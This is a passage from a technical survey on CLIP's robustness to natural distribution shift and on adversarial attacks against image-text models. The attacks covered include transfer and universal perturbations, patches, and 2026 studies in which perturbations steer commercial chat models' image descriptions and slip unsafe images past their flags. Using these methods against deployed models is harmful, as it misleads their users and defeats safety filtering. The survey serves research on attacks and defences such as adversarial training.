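If diversity in general caused the robustness, adding a second source of images should help. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, RedCaps (from Reddit) and CC-12M (from the web). No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps, which is mostly photographs, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources followed the same line relating accuracy to ImageNet accuracy.

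They then trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting models' robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs from both sources gave the same robustness. When they varied the proportions, the trend line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

A simple model with two classes shows why this might happen. Suppose that a direction w separates the classes in the training data, and that the directions w₁ and w₂ separate them best in the ordinary and the shifted test sets. The numbers r₁ and r₂ say how cleanly the classes separate in each test set. For large datasets, Nguyen and colleagues derive

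$$
\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{r_2\cos(w_2,w)}{r_1\cos(w_1,w)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})
$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the accuracy scale so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fraction is the slope of the trend line, and the amount of training data no longer appears in it.

If r₁ = r₂ and the data's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the ordinary test set and 0.4 with the shifted one, the slope is 0.5, so a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy gets 69% under shift. Four times as much data of the same kind would raise these figures to 97.7% and 84%, which lie on the same line. Data whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with both test sets would give a slope of 1 and no loss of accuracy under shift. Mixing the two kinds of data averages their directions and gives a slope between 0.5 and 1.

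Real image classifiers are far more complicated than this model, but the mixing experiments are consistent with it. In the model, robustness depends on how closely the training data resembles a particular shifted test set. A very diverse dataset can still resemble sketches less than Shutterstock does.

### Were the sketches already in the training data?

This suggests a simple explanation for CLIP's success, which we can call coverage. Sketches are new to a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of them, so CLIP's training data may already include them.

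OpenAI had already checked for a narrower problem, copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues searched for them across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs appeared after OpenAI had collected the training data. Copies therefore explain very little of CLIP's robustness, although the search wouldn't have counted images that were merely similar, such as different drawings of a banana. CLIP reads handwritten digits poorly, and a wider search found almost no similar images in its training data, as we would expect if its performance depends on what that data covers.

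In their paper on the RoZ benchmark, Wang, Jia and colleagues argue that overlap between training and test images explains at least part of CLIP's robustness. They removed test images that closely resembled training images and retested the models. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set of photographs repainted in the textures of artworks. They interpret this as a sign that CLIP benefits from overlap on natural test sets.

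The evidence is weak, partly because CLIP's training data was not available. The public Flickr collection YFCC100M was used instead, but CLIP had trained on only a filtered part of it, so some test images may have been removed for resembling photographs that CLIP never saw. ImageNet-V2 also comes from Flickr, which makes overlap more likely there than on other test sets, and CLIP's advantage is smallest on it.

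Another problem is that the detector counted a test image as a duplicate if a CLIP encoder gave it nearly the same embedding as a training image. Such images may be typical, uncluttered pictures that are easy for CLIP to classify, and removing easy images lowers accuracy whether or not the model has seen them. Wang, Jia and colleagues also found close matches for ImageNet-V2 images through Google Images, but this shows only that similar pictures are on the web. Measuring what the overlap contributes requires removing it from the training data and retraining the model.

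### Removing similar images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied this question using LAION-400M, a public dataset. Accuracy was higher on sketches that resembled training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when they had no close match in the training data, and up to 69% when they had a duplicate there. But sketches with duplicates may also be easier to classify, so the researchers retrained the model.

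They first reduced LAION to about 200 million images by removing its internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For every test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet. They then deleted each LAION image x that was more similar to t than that:

$$
s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)
$$

Here, s is the cosine similarity of two image embeddings from a CLIP encoder. The rule removes many images besides copies of test images. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a dog is a photograph, the rule removes every LAION sketch that is more similar to the test sketch than that photograph is. Afterwards, no test image had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

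For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy as the retrained model would score only about 14% on this test. For ImageNet-R, the rule deleted 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Most of CLIP's advantage remained, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images are not its main cause.

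They knew the test had a gap. After they deleted the dog sketches closest to the test images, the training set still contained sketches of cats, chairs and much else. A model could learn from these how drawings relate to objects, and from photographs what a dog looks like.

### Removing whole styles

To close this gap, an overlapping team set out a year later to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and accepted only confident answers, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from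 the photographic ones.

The table shows the average accuracy of three CLIP models on these cleaned test sets. Each model trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half what it was with the random sample. The middle row is important because the filter had also removed collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases, any of which might have helped. Putting back renditions alone restored the accuracy. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions.

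Coverage of renditions doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness, however. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the models trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as those trained on unfiltered LAION. Web photographs may cover the odd angles and backgrounds in these sets, but nobody has removed such photographs and retrained a model to check.

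### The same image or the same kind of image

The results of the two experiments by Mayilvahanan's teams seem to conflict because the experiments removed different things. The 2023 experiment removed images that resembled particular test images. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues later ran their style classifier on that training set, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images. CLIP had therefore lost the test sketches and the images most like them, but it could still learn about sketches in general, and it did well. It did much worse when the other experiment removed images of the same kind as the test images.

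In a third study, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined what lies between these two cases. They trained small CLIP models on photographs and controlled which other styles the training data included. They always tested the models on sketches of the same set of classes, with a longer list of classes as possible answers. The four other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and "quickdraw" (crude line doodles).

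| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not on the answer list | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

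Training on other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, even though the model had never seen a sketch. Adding sketches of unrelated classes raised this to about 70%. The 2023 experiment left a similar mix of images in LAION, which Kempf and colleagues suggest may explain why accuracy held up so well there, though their own datasets were far smaller.

The second row shows, more surprisingly, that seeing a style in training doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise new objects in that style. Sketches didn't help if the model had seen them for only some of the possible classes. It may have learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes, a shortcut that fails on the rest. The results were worse for doodles, where one model recognised 50.7% of those from classes it had seen as doodles but only 1.7% of those from other classes.

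Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles. These classifiers also became more robust as the mixture grew, which supports Fang and colleagues, but CLIP was consistently more robust. Captions may therefore contribute something, although the choice of images matters more.

### What robust models have in common inside

The training data must leave some trace in the network. Crabbé and colleagues looked for one in the image embeddings of 39 models. In many of the robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers in the embedding were far larger than the rest. They call these outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis, which averages the fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

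$$
K=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4
$$

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in one embedding, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. If 511 numbers are +1 or −1 and the remaining one is 50, the kurtosis is about 350.

The kurtosis of the supervised models and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions stayed near 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which had made the CLIP models less robust, also lowered their kurtosis. Outlier features could therefore be a sign of robustness when no shifted test images are available, but their absence is weak evidence against it because some robust models lack them. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that varied training data causes both the outliers and the robustness, rather than the outliers causing the robustness.

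They also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "street" or "swirly", each model's embedding encodes. CLIP models that are robust to natural shift encode many, but so do some fragile ones trained on ImageNet-Captions. Encoding many concepts is apparently not enough to make a model robust to natural shift.

Kempf and colleagues offer a more direct account. After training on more styles, their models shared more internal features between different styles of the same class, by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches. Doodles were again the exception. With suitable captions, the final embeddings of doodles lay close to those of other pictures of the same class, but the network computed them using sets of neurons that overlapped less. Such separate processing can work for classes the network saw as doodles in training and fail for classes it didn't.

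### Images the web doesn't contain

If coverage explains robustness, CLIP models should also handle artificially damaged images well, because blur, noise and compression faults are common online. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found many examples in LAION, and they argue that older tests with such damage no longer measure how models handle something new. Yet in RoZ, all four CLIP models kept a smaller share of their ordinary accuracy on damaged images than their supervised counterparts did. OpenAI's data may differ from LAION, but a few blurred pictures among hundreds of millions may also be too little coverage to help.

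To get images that were actually new, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad classes. On average, the models scored much lower on these distortions than on older ones, and their scores varied far more from model to model.

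The low scores alone don't prove that missing coverage caused them, because the designers set the hardest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The best models' scores are more informative because they matched or beat those of the best human participants, so some networks can handle images unlike anything in their training data. Many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so this isn't a result about zero-shot CLIP.

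An adversarial perturbation is new in a stricter sense than the distortions in LAION-C, which are the same for every model. An attacker computes the perturbation from a finished model's weights, so it could not have been in that model's training data. CLIP recognises a sketched banana largely because it learned from other drawings. Broader training data may or may not help against attacks, but we cannot predict from CLIP's success on sketches alone how it will classify a photograph whose pixels someone has changed to make it fail.

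## From 2022: attacks that carry over to other models, images and tasks

Most of the pixel attacks described so far require the target model's weights, which companies that sell image-reading products usually keep secret. A transfer attack instead computes the perturbation on a public surrogate model. Such attacks can fail badly, as one did against CLIP's ViT-B/32 in the RoZ benchmark. But by September 2026, perturbations computed on three public CLIP encoders made ten commercial chat models describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, about three quarters of the time.

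### Why a perturbation can work on another model

In the earlier example, "dog" leads "cat" by a similarity of 0.06, and a white-box attack narrows this lead by 0.025 for each colour step of 1/255. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the lead with respect to colour value i in the target, which the attacker can't compute. The attacker moves each value by ε in the direction that the surrogate's slopes suggest instead. For small changes, the lead in the target then falls by

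$$
\varepsilon\,(2p-1)\sum_i |g_i|
$$

Here p is the share of the sum that comes from colour values for which the direction is the same in both models. With the target's own weights, p is 1. If the two models' directions were unrelated, p would be about 0.5, and the changes that help the attack would cancel out those that hinder it.

Suppose p is 0.6. Each colour step then narrows the lead by a fifth of 0.025, or 0.005. After four steps "dog" still leads by 0.04, after twelve the two are tied, and after sixteen "cat" leads by 0.02. This is a rough guide because real slopes change as the image changes, but it may explain why transfer studies tend to use budgets of 12/255 or 16/255, while an attacker with the weights often needs less than 1/255.

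Two models may make similar predictions because they learned from similar images. If classifiers rely on faint patterns that predict the class, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, separately trained networks should learn many of the same patterns.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal layers of two public CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open chat models. They used 1,000 captioned photographs to test whether different encoders represent the same photographs as similar. The encoders agreed across several late layers, and some pairs of layers just before the end agreed more than the final layers did.

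An attacker may be able to compute the perturbation on the same encoder that a product uses. Inkawhich and colleagues noted that public download counts help an attacker guess which encoder that is. A correct guess gives a nearly white-box attack on any product that uses the encoder unchanged, and computing the perturbation on several popular encoders together reduces the risk of a wrong guess. A wrong guess can still work, because perturbations that Inkawhich and colleagues computed on CLIP also transferred to DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learned from images without captions.

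Fine-tuning an encoder for a new task doesn't reliably protect it from attacks built on the original model. *VLATTACK* (2023) used public pretrained models to attack versions that had been adapted to particular tasks. It tested five image-text systems, including CLIP, on six tasks such as captioning and answering questions about images.

### From one caption to several

Early attacks on image-text models used the target's weights. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied CLIP and two models, ALBEF and TCL, that add a third network to combine the image and text. Their attack changed the image by at most 2/255 and replaced at most one word of the caption.

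One of their tests was retrieval, in which a model has to pick the right caption for a photograph from many. Against ALBEF, changing only a word succeeded 7.3% of the time on the top-ranked caption, changing only the image 59.2%, and changing both 66.4%. The two changes can partly undo each other, depending on the directions in which they move the embeddings, so their method, Co-Attack, computes them together. For CLIP, it pushes the altered image's embedding away from the altered caption's.

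In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such altered pairs fooled other models much less often than the model used to compute them. One reason is that a photograph has many correct captions. An attack that moves the image away from "a dog on a beach" may leave it close to "a puppy playing in the sand", so another model will still retrieve a correct caption. Lu and colleagues computed Co-Attack's perturbations on ALBEF and found that the attack failed in this way on the other models for 41% to 51% of the images that had fooled ALBEF.

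Their remedy is to push the image away from all of its captions, and to do so at several image sizes:

$$
\min_{v'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(f_T(t'_i),\,f_I(g(v',s))\big)
$$

In this formula, v′ is the altered image, $t'_1$ to $t'_M$ are altered versions of its captions, g resizes the image to scale s, and $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders. The failures attributed to other captions fell from 51% to 29% on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF. They fell only from 41% to 35% on one CLIP model and from 43% to 39% on another. Using more captions makes the perturbation less specific to one image-caption pair, but it still depends on a single surrogate.

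### One perturbation for every image

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is the same for every picture, so an attacker can compute it once and publish it. *AdvCLIP* (2023) was the first such attack on CLIP, but it assumes that the attacker has the encoder the target was built from. ETU and C-PGC (both 2024) drop this assumption and compute the perturbation on one CLIP encoder for use against others.

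Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates. They look for one perturbation δ that moves the embeddings of as many images as possible away from where they started:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]
$$

This is the label-free objective that Inkawhich and colleagues used for single images, averaged over images x and over k encoders $f_i$. It compares embeddings only within the same encoder, so the surrogates can differ in architecture and embedding length.

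Running all 64 surrogates at every step would be slow. X-Transfer picks a few at a time, with a preference for those that the current perturbation hasn't yet fooled. Each encoder gets the score

$$
R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}
$$

and the encoders with the highest scores take part in the next step. $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between altered and original embeddings, so a high value means that the encoder still resists. The number $n_i$ counts how often the method has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks.

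For example, suppose that after 1,000 picks, one encoder has an average similarity of 0.8 and has been picked 100 times, which gives it a score of 1.17. A second has a similarity of 0.3 and 400 picks, and scores 0.49, so the method prefers the first. A third encoder with the same similarity of 0.3 but only 10 picks scores highest, at 1.48, because 10 picks give little evidence of whether the perturbation still fools it.

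Huang and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 12/255 with one pass over ImageNet. They drew on pools of 16, 32 and 64 public encoders and used 4, 8 and 16 of them at each step. They then tested the results on nine encoders outside the pools, including five of OpenAI's. They define success as the relative loss of performance:

$$
\text{success}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}
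$$

If an encoder's accuracy falls from 70% to 35%, the success rate is 50%. The table shows averages over the nine encoders. For methods with several versions, the row shows the version with the best average on classification. Meta-UAP was designed for ordinary image classifiers, and its perturbation comes from three networks trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Perturbation | Eight classification sets | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Finding the right caption |
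|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvCLIP* | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| ETU | 49.8% | 34.1% | 70.2% | 40.2% |
| Meta-UAP | 50.8% | 30.9% | 79.3% | 42.5% |
| C-PGC | 51.6% | 40.4% | 63.7% | 43.8% |
| X-Transfer, 1 surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 72.7% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | 69.2% | 56.0% | 86.6% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, 32 surrogates | 73.6% | 62.8% | 86.9% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, 64 surrogates | 75.6% | 63.4% | 87.6% | 71.8% |

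A success rate of 63.4% on ImageNet would cut an encoder's accuracy from 70% to about 26%. The 87.6% on CIFAR-10 is normally close to the maximum, because a fall from 90% accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing counts as 89%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified almost nine out of ten altered CIFAR-10 pictures as ships.

The two CIFAR sets and a set of traffic signs raise the overall average considerably, because even a single surrogate achieved more than 70% on them. On the other five sets, the average rose from 31% with one surrogate to 66% with 64, so using many surrogates helps more than the overall average indicates.

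Meta-UAP's perturbation did about as much damage to CLIP as those that ETU and C-PGC computed on CLIP itself, which is surprising because Meta-UAP's surrogate models never learned from captions. Some of the weaknesses that universal perturbations exploit must therefore be common to models trained with and without captions.

### What the extra surrogates contribute

Most of the gain seems to come from having a varied pool. Going from one surrogate to 16, with encoders picked at random, adds 18.5 points and gives 66.9%. Using the scoring rule instead, which prefers encoders not yet fooled, adds only 2.3 more, for 69.2%, although Huang and colleagues call this preference the main reason for X-Transfer's success.

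The simple objective also matters. Combining the selection method with ETU's more specialised loss gave an average of 48.2%, slightly below ETU alone. The images used to compute the perturbation mattered less. Photographs from the captioned collection MSCOCO gave 65.4%, nearly as much as ImageNet.

The nine targets are not among the 64 surrogates, but four are closely related to one of them. For example, the SigLIP target is a smaller model than the SigLIP surrogate, but both were trained on Google's WebLI data. The five OpenAI encoders are a stricter test because no surrogate was trained on OpenAI's private dataset. X-Transfer also beat the earlier methods on all five.

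Perturbations computed on vision transformers also worked on ResNets, but those computed on ResNets did poorly against vision transformers. An attacker using only one surrogate would therefore do better with a transformer, though no single encoder that Huang and colleagues tried came close to matching the full pool's performance.

### How visible is a change of 12/255?

A budget of 12/255 is three times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and lets each colour value change by almost 5% of its full range. A change of this size is hard to see on gravel or leaves, but it can show up as a faint texture in a clear sky or on a plain wall, so "faint" is a safer description than "imperceptible". A success rate at 12/255 is also weak evidence of how often an attacker limited to 4/255 would succeed.

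A universal perturbation also puts the same pattern on every picture, so a defender who has found the pattern once can search for it.

### Buildings, lettering and cheese

When displayed by themselves, many of X-Transfer's perturbations resemble buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering. Other perturbations that only have to cause some error usually look like meaningless texture. As the pool of surrogates grows, the shapes become clearer and the attack succeeds more often.

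However, CLIP doesn't respond to these perturbations as pictures of buildings. Huang and colleagues added the same perturbation to the images in several datasets and tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on them. The model's most common labels for food photographs were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake". It labelled 30.7% of the images in a dataset of places as "cheese factory" and 76.0% of traffic signs as the ice warning.

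The pattern probably comes from what the surrogates learned. Four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on aerial and satellite pictures produced perturbations that looked like aerial imagery, whether the attack used aerial pictures or ImageNet photographs. This fits the view that perturbations contain patterns from the training data, at least when they have to fool many models. But Huang and colleagues only speculate about why buildings are so common, because nobody has a detailed account of what the large web collections contain.

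### Open chat models

Multimodal chat models that use a CLIP encoder inherit its weakness to pixel changes, and a larger language model may not help. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked two sizes of LLaVA with access to the models' weights and a budget of 8/255. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, fell from 119.0 to 12.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 123.7 to 7.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

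These two sizes are too close to rule out a benefit from a much larger language model, which did help LLaVA with misleading sticky notes.

Adding a second encoder gave little protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a chat model that uses both DINOv2 and CLIP, then perturbed the image DINOv2 received while giving CLIP the clean one. The caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0. A real attacker couldn't normally send different copies of an image to the two encoders, but the result shows that errors from one can overwhelm correct information from the other.

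Telling the model that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation improved its captions, but so did adding a random sentence to the prompt, so the improvement may mean only that the attack had been fitted to the prompt's original wording.

X-Transfer's perturbations are a harder test of transfer because the attacker has access to neither the chat model nor its encoder. The table shows the relative loss in performance when the attack uses 64 surrogate models. MSCOCO and Flickr30k are used for captioning, and OK-VQA and VizWiz for answering questions about images.

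| Chat model | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The effects are mostly smaller than on zero-shot classification, and they vary widely. The encoder alone can't explain the variation. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 use the same encoder, yet on VizWiz MiniGPT-4 lost 4.0% and BLIP2 lost 67.3%. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an OpenAI encoder, but their losses on MSCOCO captions differ by more than 20 points. The systems connect their encoders to different language models. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 also work at different image resolutions, so Huang and colleagues had to stretch the perturbation by different amounts.

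A larger pool of surrogates didn't always strengthen the attack. On VizWiz, all four models lost slightly less with 64 surrogates than with 32.

In several examples the models described an altered landscape as a book or album cover, and "dust jacket" was among ViT-L/14's most common answers for altered ImageNet pictures. The lettering in the pattern may have caused both results.

X-Transfer can also target a description chosen by the attacker. To test this, Huang and colleagues added the attacker's sentence to the list of possible classes and measured how often an encoder matched images to it. The average over ten sentences was 80.4% of images. With a perturbation for "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a city skyline as "A shark is flying over a city." Chat models' captions were usually much less close to the attacker's sentence than this one.

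### Commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Tests on commercial models mostly use a different kind of perturbation, computed separately for each image. The attacker picks a second image and alters the first so that its embedding moves towards the second's. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how similar the chat model's description of the altered image is to its description of the second image.

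Nie and colleagues did this for 1,000 pairs of images and ten commercial models, and counted a judge score above 0.5 as a success. Their method, O-Attack, never queries the targets and uses three public CLIP encoders as surrogates. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. M-Attack, an earlier method using the same surrogates, averaged 36.2%. Some older methods succeeded less than 3% of the time, so chance matches are rare.

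O-Attack uses several late layers of the surrogates' image and text encoders, whereas most earlier methods use only the final output. Even with a single CLIP surrogate, it averaged 60.0% on six of the commercial models, so an attacker doesn't need a collection of surrogates as large as X-Transfer's.

On the same six models, O-Attack's average fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 16/255 the average colour value moved by about nine steps, which a careful viewer may notice in smooth parts of a picture, although Nie and colleagues call the changes imperceptible.

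The altered images also disrupted tasks other than description. When the models answered questions about the original picture, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Two commercial models also failed to flag most of the altered images that contained unsafe content.

A month later, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reported similar results in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* with a method called VISTA, which uses an open chat model's answers to decide where in the picture to concentrate the changes. They used eight surrogates, 100 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, and counted a score of 0.3 as a success. The table compares the two studies.

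| Study and method | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, M-Attack | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | Gemini 3.1: 38.2% | Claude 4.6: 42.8% |
| Nie and colleagues, O-Attack | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, M-Attack | GPT-5: 96% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, VISTA | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |

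Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. M-Attack's success rate on Claude is 42.8% in one study and 9% in the other, although both apparently tested the same model, since Nie and colleagues cite the document for Sonnet 4.6. The lower threshold in the second study should have raised the rate. With only 100 pairs, sampling error could shift it by several points, but not by more than 30. Comparisons between methods within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

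An attack can also count as a success even if the model describes the target picture poorly. When VISTA was tested on GPT-5, the descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target picture in 88% of cases, but all three in only 19%.

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 70% with high reasoning effort. VISTA succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64% of cases without extended thinking and in 60% with it. If the encoder has already turned the image into something that resembles another scene, further reasoning has little information to correct the error with.

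Both studies tested models that were no longer their makers' newest by December 2026. The studies still show that, in September and October 2026, an attacker with no access to a commercial model could often control its description of an image.

### Optimised patches

An adversarial patch changes only one region of the picture, and the pixels there can take any colour. The patch is plainly visible, but an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera, which is hard to do with a faint change to every pixel.

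*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a universal patch and used a printed copy to fool VGG16, a supervised classifier. The patch works in any scene because it is optimised to stand out to the network more than the real objects do. Unlike written words, patches also fool supervised classifiers, and the pattern doesn't have to mean anything to people. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *PatchZero* that patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural images, so a detector can look for those features.

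*AdvCLIP* concentrated on patches because they suit attacks in the physical world, so its weak result in the comparison with X-Transfer is little evidence of how it performs when the attacker has the target's original encoder. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) tested AdvCLIP's patches on three CLIP models and found that they did poorly at disrupting image retrieval. The 2024 paper's own patch changed the embeddings of CIFAR-10 pictures so much that the classes no longer formed separate groups. Its classification tests aren't strictly zero-shot, since they involved training extra layers on top of CLIP's frozen encoders.

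Huang and colleagues also adapted X-Transfer to patches. They optimise a pattern Δ together with a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

$$
x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x
$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the picture where the mask is 1, and the picture remains where the mask is 0. A penalty of α times the sum of the mask's values keeps the patch small. A second penalty keeps the pattern and the mask smooth.

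The patches had average success rates of 49.9% with 16 surrogates, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64 across the same eight datasets and nine encoders. With 64 surrogates, the rate on ImageNet reached 99.9%, which leaves an encoder no better than guessing.

The jump to 96.0% may not come from the extra surrogates alone, because Huang and colleagues also weakened the size penalty as the pool grew, setting α to 0.00003 for the smallest pool, 0.00002 for the middle one and 0.00001 for the largest. A weaker penalty allows a larger patch, and a patch that covers most of the object will cause errors whatever its pattern. They don't report the patches' sizes, so we can't separate the two effects. All of these tests inserted the pattern digitally, and a printed copy would have to work under changes in lighting, angle and distance.

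Adversarial training had largely protected some CLIP encoders from X-Transfer's perturbations of up to 12/255, but the patch computed with 64 surrogates was just as effective against them.

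## From late 2022: adversarial training and its effect on natural-shift robustness

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers, and researchers began adapting it to CLIP in late 2022. It makes CLIP more resistant to small pixel changes, and it protected some encoders from X-Transfer's faint perturbations, but it can undo much of CLIP's robustness to natural shift. In one adversarially trained version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is 80.1%, up from 75.5% in the original, but accuracy on ImageNet-A is only 32.5%, down from 70.8%.

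### A minimum over a maximum

Robust accuracy depends on the worst image within the budget, so adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on that image:

$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]
$$

For each batch of images, a white-box attack first searches for the perturbations δ that maximize the loss while the weights stay fixed. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to run again after each update because perturbations that fooled the model before may no longer fool it.

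For the photograph in the earlier examples, the similarities are 0.28 for "dog" and 0.22 for "cat", so the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0025. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to that probability, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.26, the probability is 0.88, about 350 times as large. Adversarial training therefore keeps adjusting the weights on photographs that the model already classifies correctly.

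Each attack step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a two-step attack roughly triples the compute needed for training and a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven. Training CLIP takes a lot of compute even without these steps, so the first defences trained OpenAI's finished model a little further on ImageNet.

### Class descriptions, old embeddings and captions

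TeCoA (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022), the first of these defences, compares the attacked image with the fixed text embeddings of ImageNet's class descriptions. Training pulls a perturbed photograph of a dog back towards the description of a dog and away from the 999 others. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the text matters because standard adversarial training breaks the alignment between images and text that zero-shot classification depends on.

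The original TeCoA recipe used a two-step attack at 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), ten-step attacks and a different optimiser work better, and some later papers report results for this improved version under the same name. TeCoA scores from different papers may therefore describe quite different models.

FARE, which *Robust CLIP* introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor text:

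$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]
$$

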